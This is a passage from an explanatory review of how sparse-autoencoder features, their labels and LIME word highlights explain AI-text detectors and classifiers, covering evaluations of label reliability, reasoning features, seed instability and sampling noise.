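where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the penalty. With the values that Dugan and colleagues chose, ηλ is 0.003, so a weight of 0.002 disappears and a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.497. A feature keeps its weight only if the training data repeatedly push it back up. They didn't choose λ for accuracy alone. They aimed for 30 to 100 weighted features active in a typical text, which is few enough to read, and took the most accurate setting in that range.

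The explanation lists the features with the largest contributions. Here is the result for a review of a machine-learning paper that GPT-4o wrote, from a version with a stricter label cutoff of 0.85:

| | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Innovative" and similar words | 0.27 |
| Phrases predicting influence on other researchers | 0.22 |
| Verbs that introduce a paper's contribution | 0.22 |
| "Particular" and "particularly" | 0.19 |
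| Next three features | 0.45 |
| Fifteen more features pointing to AI | 0.88 |
| All features pointing to a human | −0.18 |
| Constant | −0.51 |
| Score | 1.55 |

The rows add up to the score, apart from rounding, and a score of 1.55 means a probability of 82%. Without the top feature, the probability would still be 78%, and the top five supply slightly less than half of the evidence for AI. Someone who reads only the first few rows will see true but minor reasons for the flag, because the score comes from many small traits that the review shares with other GPT-4o reviews.

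The same detector, trained on COLING, gave a text by Llama 3 an 89% probability of being AI-written. One feature supplied 2.10 of the 3.10 points of evidence for AI, and without it the probability would have been about 51%. The feature's label describes phrases that AI models use when they decline personal questions. But the text is an interpretation of a newborn's blood test, and the words that activated the feature included "Please note that". The arithmetic is exact, and the feature may well be a good sign of machine writing, but a reviewer who took the label literally would look for a refusal that the text doesn't contain.

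### Explaining the old detector or replacing it

Dugan and colleagues built three versions, which differ in the model and SAEs that supply the features. The first uses the ordinary Gemma model with the published SAEs. The second keeps the ordinary model but trains the SAEs further on texts from the detection task, so that they better reconstruct its activations on such texts. For the third, they fine-tuned Gemma itself to detect AI text, which produced an accurate but opaque detector, and then retuned the SAEs on its activations.

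The table shows F1 scores with the 0.7 filter applied to all three versions. The familiar texts come from the same pool as the training data. The COLING test set contains other kinds of writing, such as English-exam essays, model-edited texts, and texts that mix human and machine passages. RAID is a separate collection.

| | Familiar texts | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural detector | 98.0 | 75.2 | 89.3 |
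| Ordinary model, published SAEs | 89.4 | 80.9 | 89.8 |
| Ordinary model, retuned SAEs | 91.0 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Neural detector's activations, retuned SAEs | 96.8 | 75.4 | 93.2 |

The second version is the best on the COLING test set by a wide margin. The filter didn't lower its score there, though it lowered the first version's from 88.9 to 80.9. But the second version doesn't explain the neural detector's flags, because its features come from a model that wasn't trained for detection, and it gives very different results on unfamiliar texts. An operator who prefers it should replace the old detector with it, so that the listed reasons come from the detector that raised the flag.

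Only the third version can serve as an explanation of the neural detector, because it uses that detector's activations. Its F1 on the test set is 75.4, compared with 75.2 for the original, and it has the same weakness on unfamiliar texts. Dugan and colleagues take these similarities as evidence that the version recovers the original's performance.

Two detectors with similar accuracy can still disagree on many texts. If each is wrong about 25 texts in 100, they could be wrong about the same 25, or they could disagree on 50. Dugan and colleagues compare overall scores but don't report how often the two detectors agree on individual texts. The logistic regression is also trained on the true authorship of texts, whereas ClassifSAE, described earlier, is trained on the original model's decisions. Nothing in the training therefore encourages the rebuilt detector to repeat the original's mistakes,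 even though mistaken flags are the ones that most need explaining.

The results on peer reviews show that the neural detector and the version built on it can differ a great deal. The researchers trained detectors to recognise reviews written by Llama 3.1 70B, then tested them on reviews by other models, with thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews. The neural detector caught 96.1% of the reviews by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the filtered version built on it caught 43.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 53% of Claude's reviews. The unfiltered version caught only 48.0%, so the filter is not the main cause. Either the neural detector used something that the pooled features don't capture, or the new classifier weighted the features quite differently.

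Another possibility is that the neural detector relies on combinations of features, which a simple sum can't represent. Dugan and colleagues replaced the logistic regression with XGBoost, which can use combinations. On RAID, at a 5% false-alarm rate, the unfiltered third version then caught 71.3% of machine texts, up from 61.5% and close to the neural detector's 74.9%. With the filter, the share fell from 64.5% to 54.8%. Combinations seem to matter in some cases, but they don't explain the whole difference.

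Surprisingly, features from Gemma without fine-tuning generalise better than the detector's own. Dugan and colleagues suggest that Gemma had already learned features of AI text from its original training data, and that fine-tuning may have discarded some of them in favour of whatever worked on the training texts. The SAE results are consistent with this. At layer 22, the fine-tuned detector needed only about 7 active features at a time, compared with 74 for the ordinary model, and its SAEs had a smaller reconstruction error. Its activations were simpler but less useful on new kinds of text. The gain on new texts needs some caution, because sources such as Wikipedia and scientific abstracts appear in both the training and test collections, as the researchers note.

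### Removing one feature from the text

A feature's contribution is exact, but its label may not describe what in the text produces that contribution. Dugan and colleagues tested the labels by having Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rewrite texts to remove one named feature at a time.

They took 500 human and 500 machine-written texts from COLING and the same number of each from the peer reviews. For each text they chose up to 50 active features at random. The rewriting model received a feature's description and had to remove that feature while changing as little else as possible. They then ran the detector on the new text and compared the change in score with the feature's original contribution. The results cover about 16,000 to 40,000 rewrites, depending on the version.

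If the label is good and the edit is precise, the two changes should match. For each feature, the researchers averaged both changes over all the texts in which they had targeted it, then calculated the rank correlation between the two averages across features. A correlation of 1 would mean that the features rank in the same order by predicted effect as by actual effect.

| | Peer reviews | COLING |
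|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.69–0.81 | 0.36–0.62 |
| Predicted and actual change in the same direction | 89–99% | 60–81% |

The ranges cover all three versions, with and without the filter. The peer-review results are strong. The weakest COLING result for direction is 60%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Changes in the feature activations explain some of the failures. For the word "paper" in peer reviews, the detector built on the neural model predicted that removing it would raise the AI score by 0.219, and the rewrites raised it by 0.229. Here the rewriting model made the change the researchers asked for. The feature's activation changed by about its full typical value, while the other active features changed by only 4% of theirs on average.

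Feature 17_9942 (number 9942 at layer 17) shows the opposite. Its label is "punctuation marks like periods and apostrophes", and in the version with published SAEs it raised the AI score by an average of 0.374 in 519 COLING texts. Editing the texts to remove this punctuation should have lowered the score by that amount, but the score rose by 0.122. The edits changed the feature's activation by only 1% of its typical value and the other active features by 22% of theirs, because it is nearly impossible to remove all full stops and apostrophes from a text and keep it otherwise the same. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the feature's contribution was real.

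Max pooling makes such failures more likely, because an edit that removes nine of ten occurrences may not change the feature's contribution at all.

Even when an edit reaches its target, the side effects can be larger than the intended effect. One COLING feature responds to proper nouns and to capitalised words at the start of sentences. It contributed 0.229 to the score, but rewriting the text to remove it lowered the score by 1.60, seven times as much, while other features changed by 36% on average. If 40 other features each contributed 0.1 and the rewrite reduced them all by 36%, the score would fall by 1.44, enough to cover the difference. In practice some changes would cancel out, but many small ones could still outweigh the feature under test.

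Rank correlation hides these differences in size because it depends only on order. Averaging over texts also hides failures on individual ones. The test supports the claim that features with large contributions usually matter more, especially in peer reviews, but it doesn't show that deleting a named feature from one student's essay would change the score by the amount shown on the screen.

The test supports the filter. For the version built on the neural detector, removing features with poor labels raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.62 on COLING and from 0.69 to 0.80 on peer reviews. Among the features that passed, the correlation in peer reviews was 0.78 for the quarter with the lowest label scores and 0.87 for the quarter with the highest. Part of this may be because features that are easy to label are also easy to remove from a text. For example, the word "thorough" is easy to describe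 and delete, while a narrative style is hard to describe and hard to remove.

These edits deliberately remove the evidence, so they don't test whether the reasons stay the same under ordinary rewording.

### Rewriting until the verdict changes

Dugan and colleagues also asked whether the listed features together account for the verdict. They had the same language model rewrite 2,500 machine-written texts from each dataset to make them look human-written. Some rewrites followed generic instructions, and others used the detector's list of features for each text. If the list contains the real reasons for the verdict, it should help the rewriting model more than generic instructions do.

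It usually did. On COLING, generic rewriting changed the verdict from AI to human for at most 21% of the texts. A single rewrite based on the feature list changed it for 27–34%, with about as much editing, and up to three rounds changed it for 53–63%. On peer reviews, the success rate after three rounds ranged from 20% to 97%. (The paper's main text gives 60–100% for all conditions, but its detailed results don't support the lower figure.)

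This is good evidence that the lists contain features that matter, since generic rewriting is a reasonable control. Dugan and colleagues also suggest that the lists are "relatively complete", because removing the listed features changed the verdict instead of revealing new signs of AI. That conclusion seems too strong for several reasons.

A changed verdict shows only that the score crossed the threshold. If a text scores 0.5 above the threshold and the rewrite removes 0.6 points of evidence, the verdict changes even if another 2 points remain. For the third version on COLING, much of the evidence remained after the rewriting, since AUROC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82 and a machine-written text still usually scored higher than a human one.

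The rewriting model could also succeed by adding signs of human writing while leaving some signs of AI writing in place. A fairer test of completeness would remove only the listed signs of AI writing and check whether the score fell to the value that the remaining contributions predict.

The list was clearly incomplete in one case. The version with the ordinary model and retuned SAEs lost only about 4% of its verdicts on peer reviews after one rewrite and about 20% after three. Dugan and colleagues explain that its evidence was spread over some 150 features that are active very often, and the rewriting model was given only the ten largest contributions in each direction. Spreading the evidence this widely makes this version harder to evade than the others, but also harder to explain with a short list.

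The researchers attacked only the rebuilt detectors, so this test can't show whether the neural detector also uses evidence that no labelled feature captures.

### Which cues should count

All the trained detectors were nearly perfect on peer reviews by the model they had learned to recognise, which made Dugan and colleagues suspicious. They looked at the features with the largest average effects in the version built on the neural detector. The table shows how many reviews contained some of them:

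| Feature label | Points to | Human reviews | Machine-written reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | GPT-4o | 11 | 54,293 |
| The word "potential" | GPT-4o | 15,012 | 92,929 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | Llama | 7 | 22,541 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | Human | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" for an opinion | Human | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing bracket followed by a full stop | Human | 45,779 | 30 |

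A detector can classify a review largely by surface features, such as the number of brackets, rather than by its meaning. On average, the header feature alone adds 0.67 to the score, enough to raise an undecided text from 50% to 66%.

The researchers may have created the cue while preparing the data. In some years, review forms had several fields, and the researchers turned each field's name into a bold header. They did this for both human and machine-written reviews, which they argue makes formatting less informative. If they are right, the cue probably comes from extra headers that GPT-4o wrote in its own reviews, perhaps because of its prompt.

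Dugan and colleagues disagree with what they take to be Kantamneni and colleagues' proposal to remove all features based on formatting. They argue that a detector has good reason to use unusual formatting if AI models produce it consistently across contexts. They would let the operator decide whether to keep each feature, which an opaque detector doesn't allow.

When Kuznetsov and colleagues inspected COLING, they found that many human texts had commas directly after line breaks, such as a paragraph that begins ", After scrubbing, allow the tattoo to sit". People don't write like this, and the researchers think the commas are left over from the processing of the original datasets. In the version of Dugan and colleagues' detector with the ordinary model and retuned SAEs, a comma after a line break is the strongest sign of human writing on COLING. It lowers the AI score by an average of 1.56,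 which would take an undecided text down to a 17% probability of being AI-written. A student whose essay has normal commas would not get this reduction. Dugan and colleagues don't report how accurate the detector is without this feature.

Topic can mislead a detector too. On COLING, the version built on the neural detector counts the feature "academic peer review feedback context" as evidence of human writing. For one human-written summary of several reviews, this feature lowered the AI score by 1.26, the largest contribution listed. The detector classified that summary correctly, but the feature would presumably lower the score of a machine-written review in the same way.

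The header cue is harder to judge because it may be a real habit of GPT-4o rather than an error in the data, but it may also disappear with another prompt or the next model. Kuznetsov and colleagues similarly found that machine text is easier to detect when the model receives a default prompt than when the prompt asks for a different style. Among the top features for the two generators, the header cue appears only for GPT-4o and the bracket cue only for Llama, while "potential" appears for both. A cue that recurs across generators is more likely to be a sign of machine writing.

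A cue can be unfair to the person being judged even if it is consistent across models. Someone who likes bold headers, never writes "I" and avoids "seems" could match several cues for AI text without using AI. If the cues are named accurately, that person can at least see the reasons for the flag and dispute them.

Dugan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels tend to be too broad. Their example is a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If the texts used for labelling contain no other "Tom", the label will be "Tom" and will get a perfect score. To see how common this is, they had language models turn some labels into search patterns, then compared each pattern's matches with the feature's real activations. About half of the labels were essentially perfect. The others, to varying degrees, also matched text on which the feature was not active. The check was informal and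 suits labels about words and punctuation much better than labels about style.

Their scoring method makes this problem hard to catch. The scoring model is given the same kind of marked snippets as the labelling model, and where the feature is inactive, the researchers mark a random word in the snippet. That word will rarely be "Tom", even if the feature is inactive on many uses of "Tom" in the collection, so the label "Tom" passes easily. Dugan and colleagues suggest adding harder counterexamples, which here would be texts that contain "Tom" without "Hello".

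The header feature's label may also be inaccurate. It refers to double colons, but the examples listed with it, such as a bold "Significance:", have only one. A reviewer who searched a flagged text for two colons in a row could find none and wrongly conclude that the feature did not affect the score.

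## Features called "reasoning": whether a feature's label can be trusted

A reviewer can check a label about brackets or colons by searching the flagged text for them. Abstract labels, such as "harmful intent" or "reasoning", are harder to check. Reasoning is the best-studied case, and two papers from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about it. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection in a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) looked for reasoning features in six models and found none that passed its tests.

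Ma and colleagues choose features by comparing texts that have a property with texts that don't. Neither paper builds a detector, but a detector's developer would choose features in much the same way and could make the same mistakes.

### Choosing the candidates

Ma and colleagues sample 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 ordinary web texts, in pieces of 64 tokens. They max-pool each feature and compute

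d = (ā_R − ā_N) / s

where ā_R and ā_N are the feature's average peaks on reasoning and ordinary text, and s is the standard deviation within the two groups. They keep the 100 features with the highest d. Depending on the model, layer and data, these had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, and by convention 0.8 is already a large difference.

Reasoning text has its own vocabulary, with many sentences that start with "Wait", "But" or "Let", so a feature for the word "wait" would get a high d even if it had nothing to do with reasoning.

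Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity makes such features likely. In their simplified model, an activation from reasoning text has a fixed part for the cue word, of size a, and a part of size b that varies with the content and is spread over n directions. The sparsity penalty λ takes λ/2 off the size of every coordinate and zeroes those that are smaller. If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the cue shrinks only from 1 to 0.9. The content has a typical size of just 0.1 in each of 100 directions, so the same subtraction removes most of it. Their theorem limits the surviving share of its squared size to

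√(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√n / 2b

which is 48% for 100 directions and 5% for 400. The model assumes, however, that the cue is the only thing all reasoning texts share. If reasoning had a common direction of its own, the penalty would spare that direction too. The researchers themselves offer the theorem only as motivation for the experiments.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

For each candidate, the researchers find the tokens on which it is most active and insert a few of them into ordinary web text. They try several methods, such as putting three tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing random words, or inserting short phrases. They then compute d again, this time between the altered and unaltered web texts, and classify the feature by whichever method had the strongest effect. These are the averages over the 14 combinations of model, layer and data in the main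 results:

| Effect of the inserted words | Share of candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 18% |
| Negligible | 26% |

The paper's headline figure, that 45–90% of candidates respond to inserted words, includes small effects. Counting only large effects, the range is 23–66%, which is still a lot for a few words in a text that contains no reasoning. The test shows that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but it doesn't rule out other causes. A feature for doubt should respond to "perhaps" to some extent, because people use that word to express doubt.

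### Rewriting the texts that activate a feature

The features that passed this test went through a harder one. Gemini 3 Pro received a feature's top tokens and some of the reasoning texts that activated it most, and wrote a hypothesis about what the feature responds to. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample. The first was text that contained the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and it succeeded if the feature's activation exceeded half of its maximum on the original texts. The second was a rewrite of an original text that kept the reasoning but changed the vocabulary, syntax or style, and it succeeded if activation fell below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early after three successes of each kind.

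None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to textbook phrases such as "The problem asks".

The 5% limit is strict, so a successful rewrite deactivates the feature. But the procedure searches for failures and doesn't measure how common they are. A feature that stays active on 27 of 30 rewrites could still fail because of the other three, although a reviewer might find it stable enough. Gemini also made the final judgment on features for which it had written the counterexamples. It would help to run the same search on features with uncontroversial labels, such as "dogs", and see how many pass.

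Ma and colleagues conclude that a difference in a feature's activation between two sets of texts provides only a hypothesis about what the feature means. They don't rule out that some features respond to both cue words and some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning is spread over many features.

### The case for the 46 features

Galichin and colleagues listed ten words that appear much more often in the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, than in written solutions to the same problems. For each of the 65,536 features in their SAE, they measured its share of the total activation across all features near those words, from two tokens before to three after. They reduced this share if the feature activated mainly near some of the ten words, then subtracted its share elsewhere to get a score. They read example texts for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46.

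This method selects features for being active around cue words, so it would be no surprise if inserting such words activated them. Steering provides better evidence. Amplifying feature 61104 raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 53.3% to 66.7%, a gain of four problems. Accuracy on MATH-500, a larger set of maths problems, rose from 93.2% to 95.0%. But the researchers chose most of the features for this experiment because they did best on MATH-500, which probably inflates the gains there. The main results also compare steering with no steering, and a comparison with randomly chosen features would be more informative.

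Ma and colleagues steered three of their own candidate features in a different model. None improved accuracy, and one reduced it from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. They call the changes "minimal" in their abstract, which doesn't fit that result. The drop doesn't show that the feature represents reasoning, because steering a model strongly in almost any direction can make its answers worse.

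Galichin and colleagues have a stronger argument that these features detect more than words. They trained an SAE on the base model, before its reasoning training, and found no directions close to those of the 46 features. Training the SAE further on reasoning text, still with the base model, produced only 4% of them, while using both reasoning text and the reasoning model produced 51–60%. If the features only detected words, the base model should have had them too, because it processed the same words. The researchers acknowledge, though, that their matching rule could miss a feature whose direction shifted when the model was retrained, so the base model may have had them in slightly different directions.

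Ma and colleagues also ran their tests on this SAE. Inserted words affected 59% or 77% of the candidates, depending on the data, and none of the 40 features that went on to the rewriting test passed it. But they chose candidates by d, so the candidates may not have included the 46 features.

The two papers partly test different things. Steering shows how a feature affects the model's output, while the insertion and rewriting tests show what in a text activates it. Someone reading the reasons for a flag needs to know what activated the feature, so "phrases such as 'I need to figure out'" would be a more useful label than "reasoning", even if amplifying the feature makes the model reason for longer.

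### Label scores depend on the examples

If labels can be wrong, the natural safeguard is to score them and discard the bad ones. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether the scores are reliable. They labelled and scored about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and varied one step of the process at a time. Their measure of reliability is

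ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within a feature)

where the variance within a feature is how much its own score moves when the process changes. A value of 1 means that features keep their scores exactly, and the researchers consider anything below 0.5 poor. An estimate can fall slightly below 0 when scores are very inconsistent. The table shows two common scores. For the simulation score, a language model predicts the feature's activation on each token from the label. For the detection score, it guesses which texts activate the feature.

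| What changed | Simulation, Pythia / Apertus | Detection, Pythia / Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 |
| Random draw of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 |
| Model that writes the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

For the last row, the researchers paraphrased the label and left the input texts unchanged, so its high values don't show that a feature stays active when someone rewords the input.

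The effect of the random draw matters most for a reviewer, because a feature's score should not depend on it. With a new draw from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation or detection scores overlapped with the previous ten about as much as chance would predict. This is not visible in average scores. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four sources of text, while individual features' scores rose and fell. A fixed cutoff, such as the 0.7 that Dugan and colleagues used, might therefore admit a different set of features if someone repeated the scoring, although their score is not one of those tested here.

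ICC can also be low because the features have similar scores, so a little noise changes their order. The labels stayed similar in meaning when the scores varied, which suggests that much of the noise comes from the scoring. A single score, high or low, is therefore weak evidence of whether a label is good.

### A different training run gives different features

SAEs trained from different random seeds can learn different features. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if that SAE had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features reappeared in nearly all of them, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

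When an SAE is used to explain a dense probe, training the SAE with a new seed can therefore replace some of the features that account for the probe's score. The score itself stays the same, because the probe's weights and the activation don't depend on the SAE.

The features that rarely reappear tend to be less interesting. They are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and respond more often to surface details. The word "substring" appears in 38.9% of their labels and 11.3% of stable features' labels. Removing them also harmed the SAE's reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable features did, even when the researchers removed four times as many. But a detector may rely on such surface details. The AI-text detector described earlier got much of its evidence from brackets and headers, and a feature that hardly affects GPT-2's next word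 could still have a large weight in that detector.

As a group, these unstable features occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they are not pure noise, but each SAE divides that part up differently. As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often, and built a new SAE from them. After brief training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary SAE. An operator could at least train a few SAEs and mark which of the listed reasons recur.

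### Absorption and splitting

A label can also fit every example and still mislead, if the feature is inactive on other text that the label describes. Suppose an SAE has one feature for poisoning in general, with direction (1, 0), and one for whatever is specific to rat poison, with direction (0, 1). A message about rat poison has the activation (1, 1). The two features reproduce it with values of 1 each, for a sparsity penalty of 2 (taking λ as 1). If the rat-poison feature instead has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it reproduces the message alone with a value of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41. Training favours the lower penalty, so the "poisoning" feature stays at zero for messages about rat poison. This effect is called absorption. Ma and colleagues describe it as competition between nested features and distinguish it from the effect in their own theorem.

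How much this matters depends on the detector. A dense probe with weights (1, 0) still gives the rat-poison message a score of 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, so only the stated reason changes. A detector trained on SAE features has to learn a separate weight for "rat poison", and it may miss such messages if its training data contain few of them. The usual label scores probably wouldn't reveal this problem, just as they wouldn't reveal that "Tom" is too broad a label for the "Hello Tom" feature described earlier.

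Feature splitting occurs when a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one, such as "poisonous foods", "poisonous plants" and "overdoses" in place of "poisoning". Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this. Two messages flagged for the same underlying reason may then have no listed feature in common. When several of the narrower features are active at once, a large contribution can also be spread across them so that none ranks near the top.

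### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

High label scores would be more reassuring if an SAE that had learned nothing scored low. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Five of the six researchers had also worked on the paper about the 46 reasoning features. The team trained ordinary SAEs alongside versions in which some weights stayed random or nearly so. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each, and another copy used the labels to guess which texts activate the feature. Random guessing would be right half the time.

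The ordinary SAE scored 0.90, and a version whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points scored 0.88. This small gap is weaker evidence against the ordinary SAE than it seems. The constraint only required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves a component of up to 0.6 that training can choose freely. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active, had no such limit. Since a label is a claim about when a feature is active, the constrained version had learned most of what the test measures.

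A more direct check is to freeze the encoder, so that each feature responds to a random direction and training sets only its threshold and decoder. About 30% of these features still had label scores above 0.7. So trained features are clearly easier to label than random ones, but a random direction can also get a plausible label with a decent score.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four SAE types they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, although the reconstructions accounted for 71% of the variance. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%. They call their findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology, not a verdict against SAEs". Small gaps on these tests are hard to interpret in either direction. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks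 Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard set of SAE measures, judged two unfit for use, and found considerable noise in the others.

### Picking a few features from thousands

One of the tests with random directions measured how well the best single feature could classify texts. At one sparsity setting, an SAE with entirely random decoder directions matched the trained one, with a score of 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will fit almost any category by luck. If someone tests 16,384 irrelevant features and accepts those with a p-value below 0.01, about 164 will pass.

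Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controls such false discoveries with knockoffs. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the category. A classifier receives the real features and their knockoffs together, and each feature gets the statistic

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|

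An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are luck. The method picks the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to film reviews and kept 129 of the 512 most active features in a small model. That many can pass only if at most 11 features have a W below the negative threshold.

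The paper concludes that the other 75% of features are noise or spurious correlations. That doesn't follow, because two near-duplicate features can split the weight so that neither passes, and a real but weak signal can also miss the threshold. The 10% limit is on the average share of false discoveries over many repetitions. It also relies on approximating the feature activations with a normal distribution, although SAE features are usually zero.

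False-discovery control protects against chance associations, but not against misleading cues. In the reasoning experiment, with 1,000 texts on each side, chance alone would rarely give even the highest-scoring of 16,384 irrelevant features a d above about 0.2. The candidates averaged 0.68 or more, so nearly all would have survived the correction. A feature for "wait" is associated with reasoning text, but it is wrong to label it "reasoning".

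Association also doesn't show what changing a feature would do. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that, in general, data on how features and outputs vary together can't determine the effect of an intervention. In one illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature most strongly associated with the task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The model's gradient correctly predicted the direction of such effects in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe fitted to the output.

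This is a serious problem for claims about how a language model works, but a smaller one for a linear detector. The gradient of a linear detector's score equals its weights, so the contribution formula already gives the exact effect of removing a feature. For detectors with more layers, researchers can test features by removing them. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* combines such removals with false-discovery control that stays valid no matter when the researcher stops testing.

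### Better ways to write and test labels

Some researchers respond to these problems by describing features without relying on example texts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) derive descriptions from the weights of the SAE and the language model. Multiplying a feature's encoder weights by the model's representation of each word shows which words should activate the feature. Multiplying its decoder direction by the model's output weights shows which words it makes more likely. For example, one feature in Gemma 2 9B makes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" more likely.

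Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top words form a coherent group. To test this, they removed 100 such features per layer, each paired with a similar non-semantic feature active at the same position. The semantic feature had the larger effect on its predicted word in 88–100% of pairs. This is much better evidence than a plausible summary of examples. However, only about a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models qualified, and that share depends on the researchers' cutoffs. Liu and Deng also found that many features help direct the model's attention, and such features may have no short description in words.

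The method is also weakest in the layers most useful for detection. In Gemma 2, semantic features are rarest in the middle layers, which Gallifant and colleagues found best for classification. In Llama 3.1 8B, hardly any features past the first third of the layers have a coherent group of activating words. The removal test checks a feature's effect on output, so it can't confirm what activates the feature. The same concern applies to *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to write a label directly from a feature's decoder direction. This avoids collecting examples and works on features the model wasn't trained on, but the decoder direction shows what a feature adds to the activation, which may differ from what activates the feature.

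Another response, which Dugan and colleagues also suggest, is to keep the example texts and use harder counterexamples. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for sentences that closely resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. For the feature labelled "poisoning", a message about rat poison would be such a sentence and would show that the label is too broad.

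## Word highlights when the text is reworded

A reviewer who sees "poisonous" highlighted doesn't have to trust that someone labeled it correctly, but does need to know whether a harmless rewording would have moved the highlight elsewhere. Much of the research on this question uses LIME, which doesn't need access to the detector's internals.

### How LIME ranks words

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME. It makes many copies of a text, removes a random selection of words from each, and has the detector score every copy. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores:

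g(z) = w₀ + Σ w_j z_j

Here z_j is 1 if the copy still contains word j and 0 if not. LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

over all the copies, where f(z) is the detector's score for a copy and π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. To keep the explanation short, LIME first picks a fixed number of words that predict the scores well and fits weights only for those. The words with the largest weights go to the top of the list.

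Suppose only two words of the message about the neighbour's dog mattered, with these invented scores:

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| "poisonous" and "dogs" | 0.9 |
| "poisonous" | 0.6 |
| "dogs" | 0.3 |
| Neither | 0.2 |

If all four copies have equal influence, the best weights are 0.5 for "poisonous" and 0.2 for "dogs". These weights are only an approximation. The fitted sum for the full text is 0.85 instead of 0.9 because this detector reacts more strongly to the two words together than to each separately.

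Such a list can reveal that a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one post, LIME's list included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

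### Different lists for the same text

The message about the neighbour's dog has 19 different words, so there are 524,288 ways to keep or remove them. LIME typically samples about 5,000 of them, and another run samples a different set. In the two-word example, a run that missed the copy with neither word would give weights of 0.6 and 0.3, while a run that missed the full text would give 0.4 and 0.1. If the detector added a fixed amount for each word, both runs would give the same weights. The noise therefore comes from both the sampling and the way the detector combines words.

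LIME's explanation can change with the number of copies it uses, even when the text and the classifier stay the same. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) varied the number of copies between 1,000 and 7,000 and compared each explanation with the one from 5,000 copies. The average similarity was 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms, 82% for tweets and 71.5% for film reviews. The film reviews were by far the longest texts, and longer texts generally need more copies. Ribeiro and colleagues had expected LIME to be fairly robust to sampling noise because it gives more weight to similar copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned that fitting LIME involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

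These percentages probably overstate the noise for someone who always uses 5,000 copies, because explanations from few copies are the least reliable. But if two runs on the same film review can differ noticeably, a reviewer cannot infer anything about the rewording when a reworded review produces a similar difference.

Other methods may be less noisy than LIME. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared LIME with SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature to different combinations of the others. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP across repeated runs. But the classifier in that study used tabular data, so the ratio may be different for text.

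### Comparing two rankings

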